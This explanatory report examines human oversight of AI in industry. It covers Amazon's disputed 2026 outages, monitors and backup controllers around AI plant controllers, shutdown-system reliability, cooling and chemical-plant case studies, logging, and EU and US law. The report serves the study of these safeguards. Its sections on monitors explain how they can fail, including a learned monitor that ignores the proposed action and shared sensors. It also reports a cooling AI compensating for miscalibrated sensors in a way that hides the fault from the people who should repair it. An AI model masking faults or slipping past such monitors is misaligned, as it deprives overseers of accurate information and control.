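The best-known recent case at a company that uses AI to write or change software has no official report. Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. The longest lasted six hours and prevented customers from paying, seeing prices or opening their accounts, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Leaked documents and the company give conflicting accounts of the cause.

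The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The newspaper had seen two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages, and the later version omitted the reference to AI. Roytburg also cites documents obtained by CNBC in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI.

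Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The company described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let one engineer's mistake spread too far. Bad advice can start an error that weak limits then make worse, so it is hard to call the cause unrelated to AI if the engineer would not have made the mistake without the advice.

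A link to the wiki page with the date of its last edit might have been enough to raise the engineer's doubts, even without an explanation of the model. Amazon has not published what the tool displayed, how long the engineer had to decide or whether anyone else reviewed the change.

The reported remedy is also disputed. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that it had no such requirement. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites other leaked documents that describe a 90-day programme of "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 of the most important retail systems.

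The approval rule, if it exists, could help because a senior engineer may know that a wiki page is out of date. But if AI tools increased the number of changes and her hours for review stayed the same, she would have less time for each change, and the extra approval could become a formality. A rule limited to code written by AI would also miss changes that an engineer types in himself after reading bad advice.

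Amazon had already had a similar dispute with the Financial Times, which reported that AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. GeekWire reports that Amazon acknowledged one limited disruption in December 2025 and attributed it to a user's mistake in setting access controls. User error is a weak explanation on its own, since the tool, the permissions and the lack of a second check may all have made the mistake easier to make.

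Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the Amazon outages as a reminder of what can go wrong when companies deploy AI. The reminder may be useful, but it is not evidence of what caused the outages. Until Amazon or an independent investigator publishes the technical record, the safest conclusion is that one engineer acted on bad AI advice and that the wider role of AI is unknown.

### Incidents missing from the public record

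Incident databases can make disputed cases look settled. *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, includes an AI-generated summary that attributes the outages to poor review of AI-generated code and lists AWS among the affected services. Amazon denies both points. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views, but a researcher counting entries by cause could still record this one as a confirmed failure of AI-written code.

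Databases built from news reports also miss incidents that journalists never hear about. Journalists are much less likely to hear about a factory that scraps a batch because an AI recommended the wrong temperature than about a failure that leaves thousands of people unable to shop, and the factory has little reason to tell them. In aviation, by contrast, governments investigate serious accidents and pilots can report near misses confidentially. The shortage of official reports on AI in factories is therefore not evidence that such failures are either rare or common.

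A short entry about an accident may also leave out facts needed to judge the oversight. "The operator failed to intervene" could describe someone who ignored a clear alarm or someone who had no alarm and half a second to act. A useful report would record what was on the screen, how long the operator had to act, whether the operator could stop the system, how often the system had been right before, and which version of the model was running. Companies would also have to report the errors that people caught in time.

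### Why accidents cannot show how often oversight works

Even a complete record of accidents would not show how often overseers succeed. Suppose the AI systems in an industry make 1,000 dangerous errors a year, and every error that overseers miss causes an accident. Investigators would have ten accidents to study if overseers caught 99% of the errors, and 500 if they caught only 50%. In both cases, oversight failed in 100% of the accidents investigated, so that percentage does not distinguish excellent overseers from poor ones. Someone also has to count the errors that overseers caught before they did harm.

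The same problem affects the search for causes. Knight's staff ignored warning emails before a disaster, but they may have ignored similar emails for years without any loss. An investigator would have to compare days with accidents to ordinary days to learn whether a habit makes accidents more likely. Investigations are much better at showing how a failure can happen. One case is enough to show, for example, that an unenforced limit will not stop a computer.

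Human oversight succeeded on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. The aircraft had the same faulty sensor on a flight from Bali to Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, cut the power to the stabiliser and landed safely. Most people know about that flight only because the next one crashed. The crew's entry in the maintenance log did not mention the stall warning or the procedure they had used, so neither the mechanics in Jakarta nor the next crew could learn of them from the log.

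## Engineering limits, shutdown systems and logs

After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing limited what MCAS could do. A plant can similarly limit what an AI can do, even if nobody can follow the AI's reasoning. To set those limits, the plant's engineers need to know which conditions are dangerous and how the plant responds to its controls, but not why the AI chose a particular setting.

### A monitor and a backup controller

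In one common design, the AI proposes an action and a separate monitor predicts what the action would do to the plant. If the predicted result is within the safe range, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a simple backup controller takes over. The backup may waste energy, but engineers can read its rules and test it thoroughly.

A hypothetical chemical reactor normally runs at about 150°C and may run out of control above 190°C. The monitor is meant to keep it below 175°C. An independent safety layer, with its own thermometer and valve, cuts off the feed at 180°C. The AI proposes reducing the cooling to save energy, which would heat the reactor by 1.5°C a minute.

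The monitor checks the reactor every five minutes, so the temperature could rise by 7.5°C before the next check. Even if the backup then opened the cooling valve fully, the reactor would warm by another 6°C before it started to cool. The engineers add 4°C for errors in the prediction, so the highest temperature they have to allow for is:

current temperature + 7.5 + 6 + 4

If the reactor is at 155°C, the result is 172.5°C and the monitor allows the action. At 160°C the result is 177.5°C, so the monitor blocks the action and the backup takes over. A monitor that only compared the current temperature with 175°C would allow the action at 170°C, and the reactor could then reach 183.5°C even if the prediction were correct.

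This design depends on a good model of the reactor and a backup that can keep the reactor safe, but it doesn't require an explanation of the AI. If scale builds up in the cooling pipes, the reactor might warm by 20°C instead of 6°C after the valve opens. An action that the monitor accepted at 157°C could then take the reactor to 184.5°C unless the independent safety layer cut off the feed.

### How often a shutdown system fails

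The international standard IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective equipment working when something goes wrong. Engineers estimate how often the plant will need a safety function, such as cutting off a reactor's feed, and how likely it is to fail when needed.

A shut-off valve may sit unused for years, and if it sticks, staff may not find out until the next test. Suppose such valves stick at a rate of 1% a year and the plant tests its valve annually. A valve that sticks will stay stuck for half a year on average, so the chance that it is stuck at any given moment is 0.01 × ½ = 0.005. That falls in the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels, which runs from 0.001 to 0.01.

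If the reactor needs the shutdown system once every two years, the expected number of dangerous events is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 a year, or one every 400 years. An AI that runs the reactor closer to its limits might double the demands to one a year. The shutdown system would work as well as before, but the risk would double to one dangerous event every 200 years. Testing the valve every six months would halve the probability of failure and return the risk to one event every 400 years.

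Demands on the shutdown system can also double when the AI makes no more mistakes than the controller it replaced. Suppose the temperature climbs dangerously five times a year and operators correct it nine times out of ten. The shutdown system then faces an average of 0.5 demands a year. If the operators become complacent and correct it only eight times out of ten, the average rises to one a year. An AI that keeps the plant steadier could instead reduce demands. After installing an AI, a company should therefore count how often its shutdown system acts and compare the count with what its safety engineers assumed.

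The calculation assumes that whatever causes the demand doesn't also disable the shutdown system. Suppose the AI and the shutdown system share a thermometer, and one demand in ten arises because the thermometer reads too low. In those cases the AI overheats the reactor and the shutdown system does nothing. The expected number of dangerous events becomes 0.5 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.005), or about 0.052 a year (one every 19 years), which is far more than doubling the demands would cause.

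### AI inside a safety function

A company might also want to use AI as the safeguard, for example a camera network that stops a robot when someone comes too close. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers this use of AI, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment (like the one on the invented reactor), and the use of AI to design safety functions.

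A neural network's probability of failure is harder to estimate than a valve's. Engineers can look up how often similar valves stick, but a network doesn't wear out and instead fails on particular inputs. These might include a person in a reflective jacket, and the network may fail every time it receives them. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 0.005, engineers would need about 600 demands without a failure, which would take 1,200 years at one demand every two years. They can stage the demands instead, but the estimate becomes less reliable the less the staged cases resemble real ones.

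TR 5469 describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies behind it, are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as a comprehensive guide for developers of safety-related systems. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and the examples part was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. For now, a company that wants to use a neural network in a safety function has little agreed guidance on how much evidence is enough.

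### Cooling systems at Google and elsewhere

Google gave an AI control of its data-centre cooling in stages. At first the AI only made recommendations, which staff could carry out or ignore. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that these saved about 40% of the energy used for cooling. But operators said that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, according to Google's own account, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). In 2018 Google announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

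Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits. If the AI breaks a limit, the cooling switches to a neutral state. Operators can also switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time.

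The AI saved 12% at launch and about 30% after nine months. Google kept it within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings for greater safety. The difference between 40% and 30% doesn't show how much those limits reduced the savings, because the two figures may come from different data centres and periods. Gamble and Gao also don't report how often the local system rejected an action or an operator took over.

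A later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), describes a similar system in much more detail. In two three-month experiments, one on a university campus and the other in a complex with shops, flats and a clinic, an AI and the conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days. With the AI in control, the cooling used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the complex.

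Every five minutes, the AI generated 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 limits on what it could do. It then predicted the effects of each combination and discarded any that seemed likely to break one of 24 limits on the resulting conditions, such as water flow. It added a safety margin that grew when its neural networks' predictions differed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the conventional controller took over if no safe action remained.

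Engineers could read the model used by the invented reactor's monitor, but Luo and colleagues' monitor relied on neural networks for its predictions, so it was as opaque as the AI. They acknowledge that it enforced the 24 limits only when its predictions were right. The conventional controller had rarely varied its settings, so networks trained on its records often based their predictions only on the plant's current state and not on the proposed action. A monitor that uses such predictions can't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

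The researchers found the fault by changing one input at a time. For example, they moved a chiller's target temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as cooling engineers expected. Tests like this can expose a bad model without explaining how it works.

The AI kept within the 24 limits about as often as the conventional controller did. Both sometimes broke them, partly because people had set some limits too tight. Small violations are acceptable in an air-conditioning system, and the buildings' own control systems had further safety checks. A reactor would need stronger guarantees than a learned prediction can give.

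### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI controls two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant's conventional automatic controls could not manage these valves well, so operators used to set them by hand. Yokogawa, the AI's supplier, first trained it on a simulator. Operators then entered the AI's recommended settings themselves before it began controlling the valves directly.

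Yokogawa (2022) announced that the AI had run the column for 35 days. A year later, the plant's owner formally adopted it after a test of almost a year, with a pause for maintenance. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the AI had used 40% less steam than manual control. These are the supplier's figures, and Yokogawa did not alternate between the AI and manual control the way the cooling researchers alternated between their two controllers.

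The first test provides almost no evidence about rare accidents. A plant that needs its shutdown system once every two years has about a 95% chance of getting through any 35 days without needing it.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff recall that operators repeatedly phoned a manager during those 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They are now comfortable with it, and one member of staff puts its reliability at "100%". This fits the claim that opacity erodes trust, at least at first, and suggests that a good record can restore it. But complete confidence also leads people to stop checking. The phone calls are a concern too, because an operator who feels she needs permission to stop the AI may lose valuable minutes in an emergency.

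Staff also said they were not worried about the AI because the plant has separate safety instrumentation and they can return to normal control. But for these two valves, normal control used to mean an operator adjusting them by hand. If Bainbridge is right, operators' skill at this will fade now that the AI does the work.

### AI agents in plants

Yokogawa has since applied the same method to a larger process. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated AI agents were helping to remove acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company trained the agents on a simulator, then connected them to the plant's control system to use its existing safety functions, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. Petroleum Australia's *Yokogawa implements AI agents at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* reports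 that, in initial results, the plant used 10–15% less steam and 10–15% less amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

These agents learned by trial and error to adjust a particular process, whereas agents built on large language models work from written instructions and can take on many kinds of task. Public evidence of a language-model agent directly controlling a plant is hard to find. Lee and colleagues place agentic AI in a phase of manufacturing that runs from 2025 to 2035.

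General-purpose robot models are also at an early stage. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) checked 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety and speed of response. Even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria. A language model helped make the 48,276 judgments, which the researchers validated against those of experts.

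*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in seven countries, including the United States. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and valves. The guidance places predictive models mainly in these systems and language models mainly in the business networks above them. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment, partly because they can produce plausible but false information.

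CISA recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. But if a controller acts every five minutes, an operator would have to approve 288 decisions a day, and Google's operators found even carrying out recommendations too much work. A more practical option in the guidance is to require human intervention when a reading crosses a safety threshold, sensors give conflicting readings or the plant changes state. In the invented reactor, for instance, an operator's approval could be required when the two thermometers differ by more than 3°C, instead of every time the AI adjusts the cooling.

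The guidance also tells plants to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and to practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, including what operators can hear or feel. It recommends sending data out to an AI without giving it permanent access to the plant's network. For example, an agent that predicts when a generator will need repair can work from exported readings and does not need to be able to stop the generator. CISA encourages companies to explore explanation tools, but considers it an open question whether these tools are adequate for operational technology.

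### What to log

If the reactor overheats despite its safeguards, investigators will need to know what the AI, the monitor and the operator each did. The table lists what the plant should record, even if the law requires less.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings as they reached the AI, with the time | Whether its information was false or out of date |
| Versions of the AI, the monitor and the control software | Whether a later test uses the same system |
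| The AI's proposed action | Whether the AI made the first mistake |
| The monitor's prediction, limits and decision | Whether it misjudged a dangerous action |
| The command sent and the valve's measured position | Whether the equipment obeyed |
| Alarms and readings on the operator's screen | What the operator could have known |
| Overrides, with the person, time and reason | Whether the operator corrected an error or added one |
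| Changes to limits and disabled alarms, with who approved them | Whether someone had weakened the safeguards |

Model versions are easy to overlook. Luo and colleagues retrained their AI every day, so a test of Friday's model might not reproduce a decision from Monday. During the experiment, engineers also changed the software that turned the AI's decisions into commands. Even accounts of the Yokkaichi plant from Yokogawa, the supplier, are hard to reconcile. In 2023 it cited the AI's ability to keep working unchanged after maintenance as a sign of robustness, but its later account describes a new version that started in April 2022, after the maintenance. Both accounts could be true if the old version would have worked but Yokogawa replaced it anyway. Only a dated record of versions would show which one produced which results.

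The log should also store the AI's output, because rerunning the model may produce a different result. The cooling AI occasionally chose an action partly at random to learn from what happened, and language models usually have some randomness built in. CISA recommends giving an AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. If an agent uses an engineer's login, investigators may blame the engineer for something the agent did.

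Such records can take up little storage space. The cooling AI used 50 sensor readings and 12 settings, and made 25 predictions for each combination of settings it considered. Saving these 87 numbers for the chosen combination every five minutes would take about 73 megabytes a year. Saving the predictions for all 100,000 combinations would take far more space and rarely be worth it.

A good log lets engineers test possible causes without explaining the neural network. Suppose the reactor overheated after the monitor accepted an action based on a reading of 157°C, and the log shows that an independent thermometer read 163°C then. When engineers rerun the saved monitor with 163°C, it blocks the action, which suggests that the monitor's thermometer was faulty.

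Logs are useful before an accident as well. If the monitor blocked 40 actions in January and 90 in February, the AI may be getting worse or the plant may be changing. Logs of blocked actions also record some of the errors that never became accidents, which accident investigations miss.

### Harm within the limits

A limit protects people only from a danger that someone has thought of and can measure. The reactor's monitor would not respond to a toxic by-product that formed at 165°C, because every temperature below 175°C counts as safe. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but struggled to list all of them in advance. Some combinations of limits also left the AI with no permitted action, so adding more limits does not always help. An experienced operator is still valuable because she may notice something that no rule covers, such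 as an odd smell.

Limits also depend on sensors, which can drift. If the reactor's main thermometer reads another 0.5°C too low each month, the 4°C margin is gone after eight months, although every reading still looks normal. In the cooling experiments, an AI learned to compensate for some badly calibrated sensors, which saved energy but can also hide the fault from the people who should repair it. Comparing sensors is safer. For example, when only one chiller was running, the water leaving it should have been about as warm as the water in the shared pipe. A small, steady difference could come from the sensors' slightly different positions, but a growing one would suggest that a sensor was drifting.

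An AI can do a lot of damage without breaking a safety limit. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) draws on two building projects to describe systems that heat and cool at the same time, wear out equipment by switching it too often, or make rooms uncomfortable. It reports that operators often turn a system off after occupants complain, even once someone has fixed the problem. The paper doesn't measure how common these failures are. Similarly, a batch in a chemical plant can stay below 175°C throughout and still be too impure to sell. Laboratory tests would catch this, but perhaps only after the plant had made several more batches.

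Unfair treatment is even harder to prevent with a limit on each decision. Zalando's limits on weekly price changes, for example, don't show whether its prices treat customers fairly. Suppose scheduling software has to fill 80 night shifts a month from a staff of 20, and no one may work more than eight. It could give eight shifts to each of ten workers and none to the other ten without breaking the rule. A manager would find nothing wrong in any one worker's rota, so someone has to compare the rotas of the whole staff. The company could also limit the difference in night shifts between workers, but it would first have to decide whether someone who asked for night shifts should count the same as someone who had no choice.

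## Legal requirements for human oversight at work

Whether a company must assign someone to supervise an AI system depends largely on where the company operates and what the system does. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and which the EU amended in July 2026, has the most detailed rules. Its oversight duties cover only systems that it classifies as high-risk, which excludes much of the AI in factories, warehouses and shops.

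### Which systems the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what it is for, not how opaque it is. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU safety laws and that an outside body must assess before sale. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, the list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It also includes software for recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks by individual behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers.

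| System | High-risk? | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that checks circuit boards for defects | Usually not | – |
| Software that sets the price of a coat | No | – |
| Software that ranks job applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that allocates work using workers' past behaviour | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in the electricity supply | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
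| Gas monitor for explosive atmospheres | Yes, if the product needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Collision detection on a factory robot | Yes, if the product needs outside assessment | Machinery law applies instead |

The gas monitor and the collision detector are examples of safety components from the European Commission's draft guidelines, as reported in datalawgy's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) were still a draft for comment in May.

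The 2026 amendments clarify that AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component. A factory could therefore assign an inspector to the circuit-board camera without meeting any of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Like every deployer, it would still have to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The EU weakened this duty in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, describes the earlier obligation to ensure that staff had sufficient knowledge as too burdensome, particularly for small firms.

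A system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. This makes the AI in the hypothetical chemical reactor hard to classify. It is meant to save energy, but a bad setting could overheat the reactor. The company could argue that the independent shutdown system removes the danger, but a regulator could reply that shutdown systems sometimes fail.

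Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the EU AI Act, a company can't avoid the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer, because human involvement has no effect on classification, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a hiring tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a manager makes the final decision. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people, as software that evaluates individual workers usually does.

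### One factory, two sets of duties

Suppose a factory buys software that records how fast and accurately each worker assembles parts, predicts who will do best at each station, and draws up the rota. The software company is the provider and the factory is the deployer. The factory names a shift manager as the overseer.

| Subject | Software company | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19, 26) | Builds in automatic logging; keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
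| Information (Articles 13, 26) | Writes instructions that cover purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures | Follows the instructions; makes sure the data it supplies are relevant and representative |
| Oversight (Articles 14, 26) | Designs the software so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
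| Problems (Articles 20, 26) | Corrects, disables or withdraws software that breaks the rules | Monitors the software, suspends it if it presents a risk, and reports serious incidents |
| Workers (Article 26) | – | Informs affected workers and their representatives before first use |

Article 14 requires the provider to supply the software in a form that lets the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. In this factory, the provider might warn in the instructions that predictions are unreliable for anyone with less than a month at a station. The manager would need to see which workers that affects and be able to replace the software's rota with her own.

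These duties correspond closely to two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose, epistemic access and causal power. They do less to ensure fitting intentions. If the manager's bonus depends on output, she has a reason to keep a productive but unfair rota, and nothing in Articles 14 or 26 expressly forbids the factory from paying her that way.

Article 13 requires the software to be transparent enough for the factory to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but the instructions only have to describe any ability to explain an output "where applicable". A provider could therefore probably sell an opaque model if it thoroughly documented the model's accuracy and weaknesses. The rule is defensible because explanations have often failed to help people reject wrong advice.

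The rule on automation bias is weaker because awareness of the bias may not be enough to prevent it. Many of Manzey's students accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. The Act requires providers to test a high-risk system against measures chosen beforehand, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to test how many of the system's errors an overseer catches. It also sets no minimum time per decision. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, although a regulator could argue that the "necessary support" for someone who reviews 500 cases a day includes more time.

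The rules on logs leave similar gaps. Article 12 requires the software to record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation, but it specifies the contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who checked a match. The factory's log could therefore comply without showing what was on the manager's screen. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. A worker who discovers in August that the software has kept her off the better-paid shifts since January may find that the first records are gone.

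A deployer can also become a provider. If the factory bought software meant only for scheduling machines and began using it to rank workers, it would change the software's intended purpose and take on the provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to share documentation and known weaknesses with the factory, unless it had clearly stated that the software must not be turned into a high-risk system.

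### Later deadlines and older systems

These rules were originally due to apply to high-risk systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026, and to those covered by product safety law from 2 August 2027. The amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU attributed the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. A factory that installs the rota software today therefore has more than a year before Article 26 requires it to assign an overseer.

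An AI system already on the market before the European Union's high-risk rules start to apply may never have to meet them, because they cover such a system only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption also extends to new copies of an old design. If a software company lawfully sold one copy in 2027 before the rules began to apply, it could sell the same version to another factory in 2030 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, but systems for private factories have no such deadline.

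This gives companies a reason to leave old designs unchanged, including ones they could make easier to oversee. It could also cause disputes about retrained models, because retraining on new data may change a model's behaviour considerably without changing what an engineer would call its design.

### AI in machinery

Before the amendments, the full AI Act was due to apply to AI safety components in machinery, alongside machinery law. The EU has now moved machinery to a section of the Act's annex that lists products subject to only a few of the Act's provisions. Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 no longer apply directly to a robot's collision detector, even if it is high-risk. In principle, its manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes*.

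Instead, the Commission has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's requirements for the system itself, including logs, information and human oversight, and several of the manufacturer's duties, such as incident reporting. They don't have to reflect Article 26, so the right-hand side of the factory's table might not carry over to machinery, although most of the left-hand side would.

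A factory with an AI-controlled robot would still have to assess risks and train its workers under ordinary workplace safety law. But this change could remove the factory's specific duty under the AI Act to give an overseer competence, training and authority. If the robot also scored its operators' performance, that function would probably be high-risk under Annex III, and Article 26 would apply to it.

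The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that develops through machine learning. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable changes in that behaviour after sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. These engineering limits work without anyone understanding the model. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why.

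For autonomous vehicles and other mobile machines, the regulation also covers remote supervision. Where such supervision is relevant for a driverless warehouse truck, for example, the supervisor must receive an accurate view of the truck's movements and an alert when a dangerous situation requires her to intervene. Remotely, she can only start the truck, stop it or send it to a safe position. The truck must not run when the supervisory function is off.

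The record-keeping rules are more specific than those in Article 12. For software that performs safety functions, manufacturers must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years. An investigator could use the log to tell which version was running when the truck hit someone, though the regulation allows these records to be used only to show authorities that the machine complies.

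An outside body has to assess machine learning that performs a safety function through self-evolving behaviour. It is unclear whether this requirement covers a network that stopped learning before it was sold. If it doesn't, a manufacturer might avoid both the outside assessment and the high-risk classification, which depends on that assessment. Until harmonised standards appear, manufacturers have to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology to limit their liability, according to Taylor Wessing (2026).

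### Employment law

The AI Act lets EU countries keep or adopt rules that protect workers better. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body elected by the staff, before introducing technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The rota software would qualify, and the council also has a say in how working hours are distributed. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A 2021 reform requires employers to inform the council when they plan to use AI in work processes, and the council may call in an expert at the employer's expense to assess it.

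Requiring a works council's agreement gives workers power before their employer introduces an AI system, whereas Article 26 of the AI Act only requires the employer to inform them. A council could make its agreement conditional on a monthly comparison of everyone's night shifts. But these rights do not help workers in a workplace without an elected council, and a council may accept a poor system in exchange for concessions such as job guarantees.

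The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery services. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If software flags a courier for fraud, a person must decide whether to suspend or close her account. The company has to give her written reasons, and if she asks for a review, it must answer within two weeks.

The directive also does more than the AI Act to protect overseers. Platforms must provide enough staff to oversee automated decisions, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override them. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline staff for using that authority. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. The directive does not cover an ordinary factory's rota software, even if that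 software makes much the same decisions.

California enacted a law in September 2026 on firing decisions that employers leave to AI alone. An employer can technically comply with a rule against AI-only decisions by having a manager approve every recommendation in a few seconds. The state's privacy regulations, which apply to automated employment decisions from January 2027, have a stricter test for human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who sees only a recommendation to fire someone would not meet these requirements.

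### Workplace safety in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, has no rule specific to AI, but employers' existing duties still apply, including the general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. Rules on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance apply whether a neural network or a conventional program controls the machine.

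An employer can't hand this responsibility to the network's supplier. Suppose a robot's camera fails to recognise a worker in a reflective jacket and the robot strikes her. Even if nobody knew about that weakness, it is well known that robots can hit people, and a fence or pressure mat might have prevented the injury. The general duty is less helpful for assigning an overseer, because it doesn't specify what the overseer must know or how much time the overseer needs. An employer may learn only after an accident that OSHA considers its supervision inadequate.

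### Twelve mistaken assumptions

Laws that require human oversight rest on the assumption that a person can provide it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, challenged twelve common assumptions about such oversight. The table summarises them.

| Mistaken assumption | What can go wrong |
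|---|---|
| The system will work only in the conditions it was designed for | It meets unusual light or damaged road markings |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | It doesn't recognise that a case is unusual |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgment | Its recommendations steer people's choices |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | The person accepts whatever the system recommends |
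| Overseers have the authority to decide | They fear the consequences of an override |
| People and machines work better together | Each makes the other's weaknesses worse |
| Overseers have suitable means to override | The controls are slow or unclear |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | They create false confidence in unusual cases |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | The errors are too subtle to notice |
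| Overseers know what to do | The organisation gives them no clear procedure |
| Overseers are able to do the task | They are distracted or overloaded when they have to take over |
| Overseers have fitting intentions | Their targets reward speed over fairness |

The EDPS illustrates the problem of authority and controls with a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Advisers were officially allowed to override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated demands for the repayment of welfare benefits, staff processed many notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

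These cases show that the assumptions can fail, but not how often. Some of the examples are also oversimplified. The EDPS writes that the 737 MAX pilots became distrustful of MCAS, but the first crew's manuals had not described it. The evidence on fairness is stronger. In an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests first. Under Article 26, a factory could appoint any of these participants to oversee its hiring software if they had the right training and authority.

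The EDPS recommends treating human oversight as one safeguard among several, and giving overseers enough time, training and protection from reprisals. Its paper is not a legal interpretation, so it adds no duties to those in the AI Act.

### Whether the rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green raised a more fundamental objection in his 2022 law journal article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies expect. As a result, he argued, the policies give agencies a false sense of security about adopting flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors escape accountability for the harm those algorithms cause.

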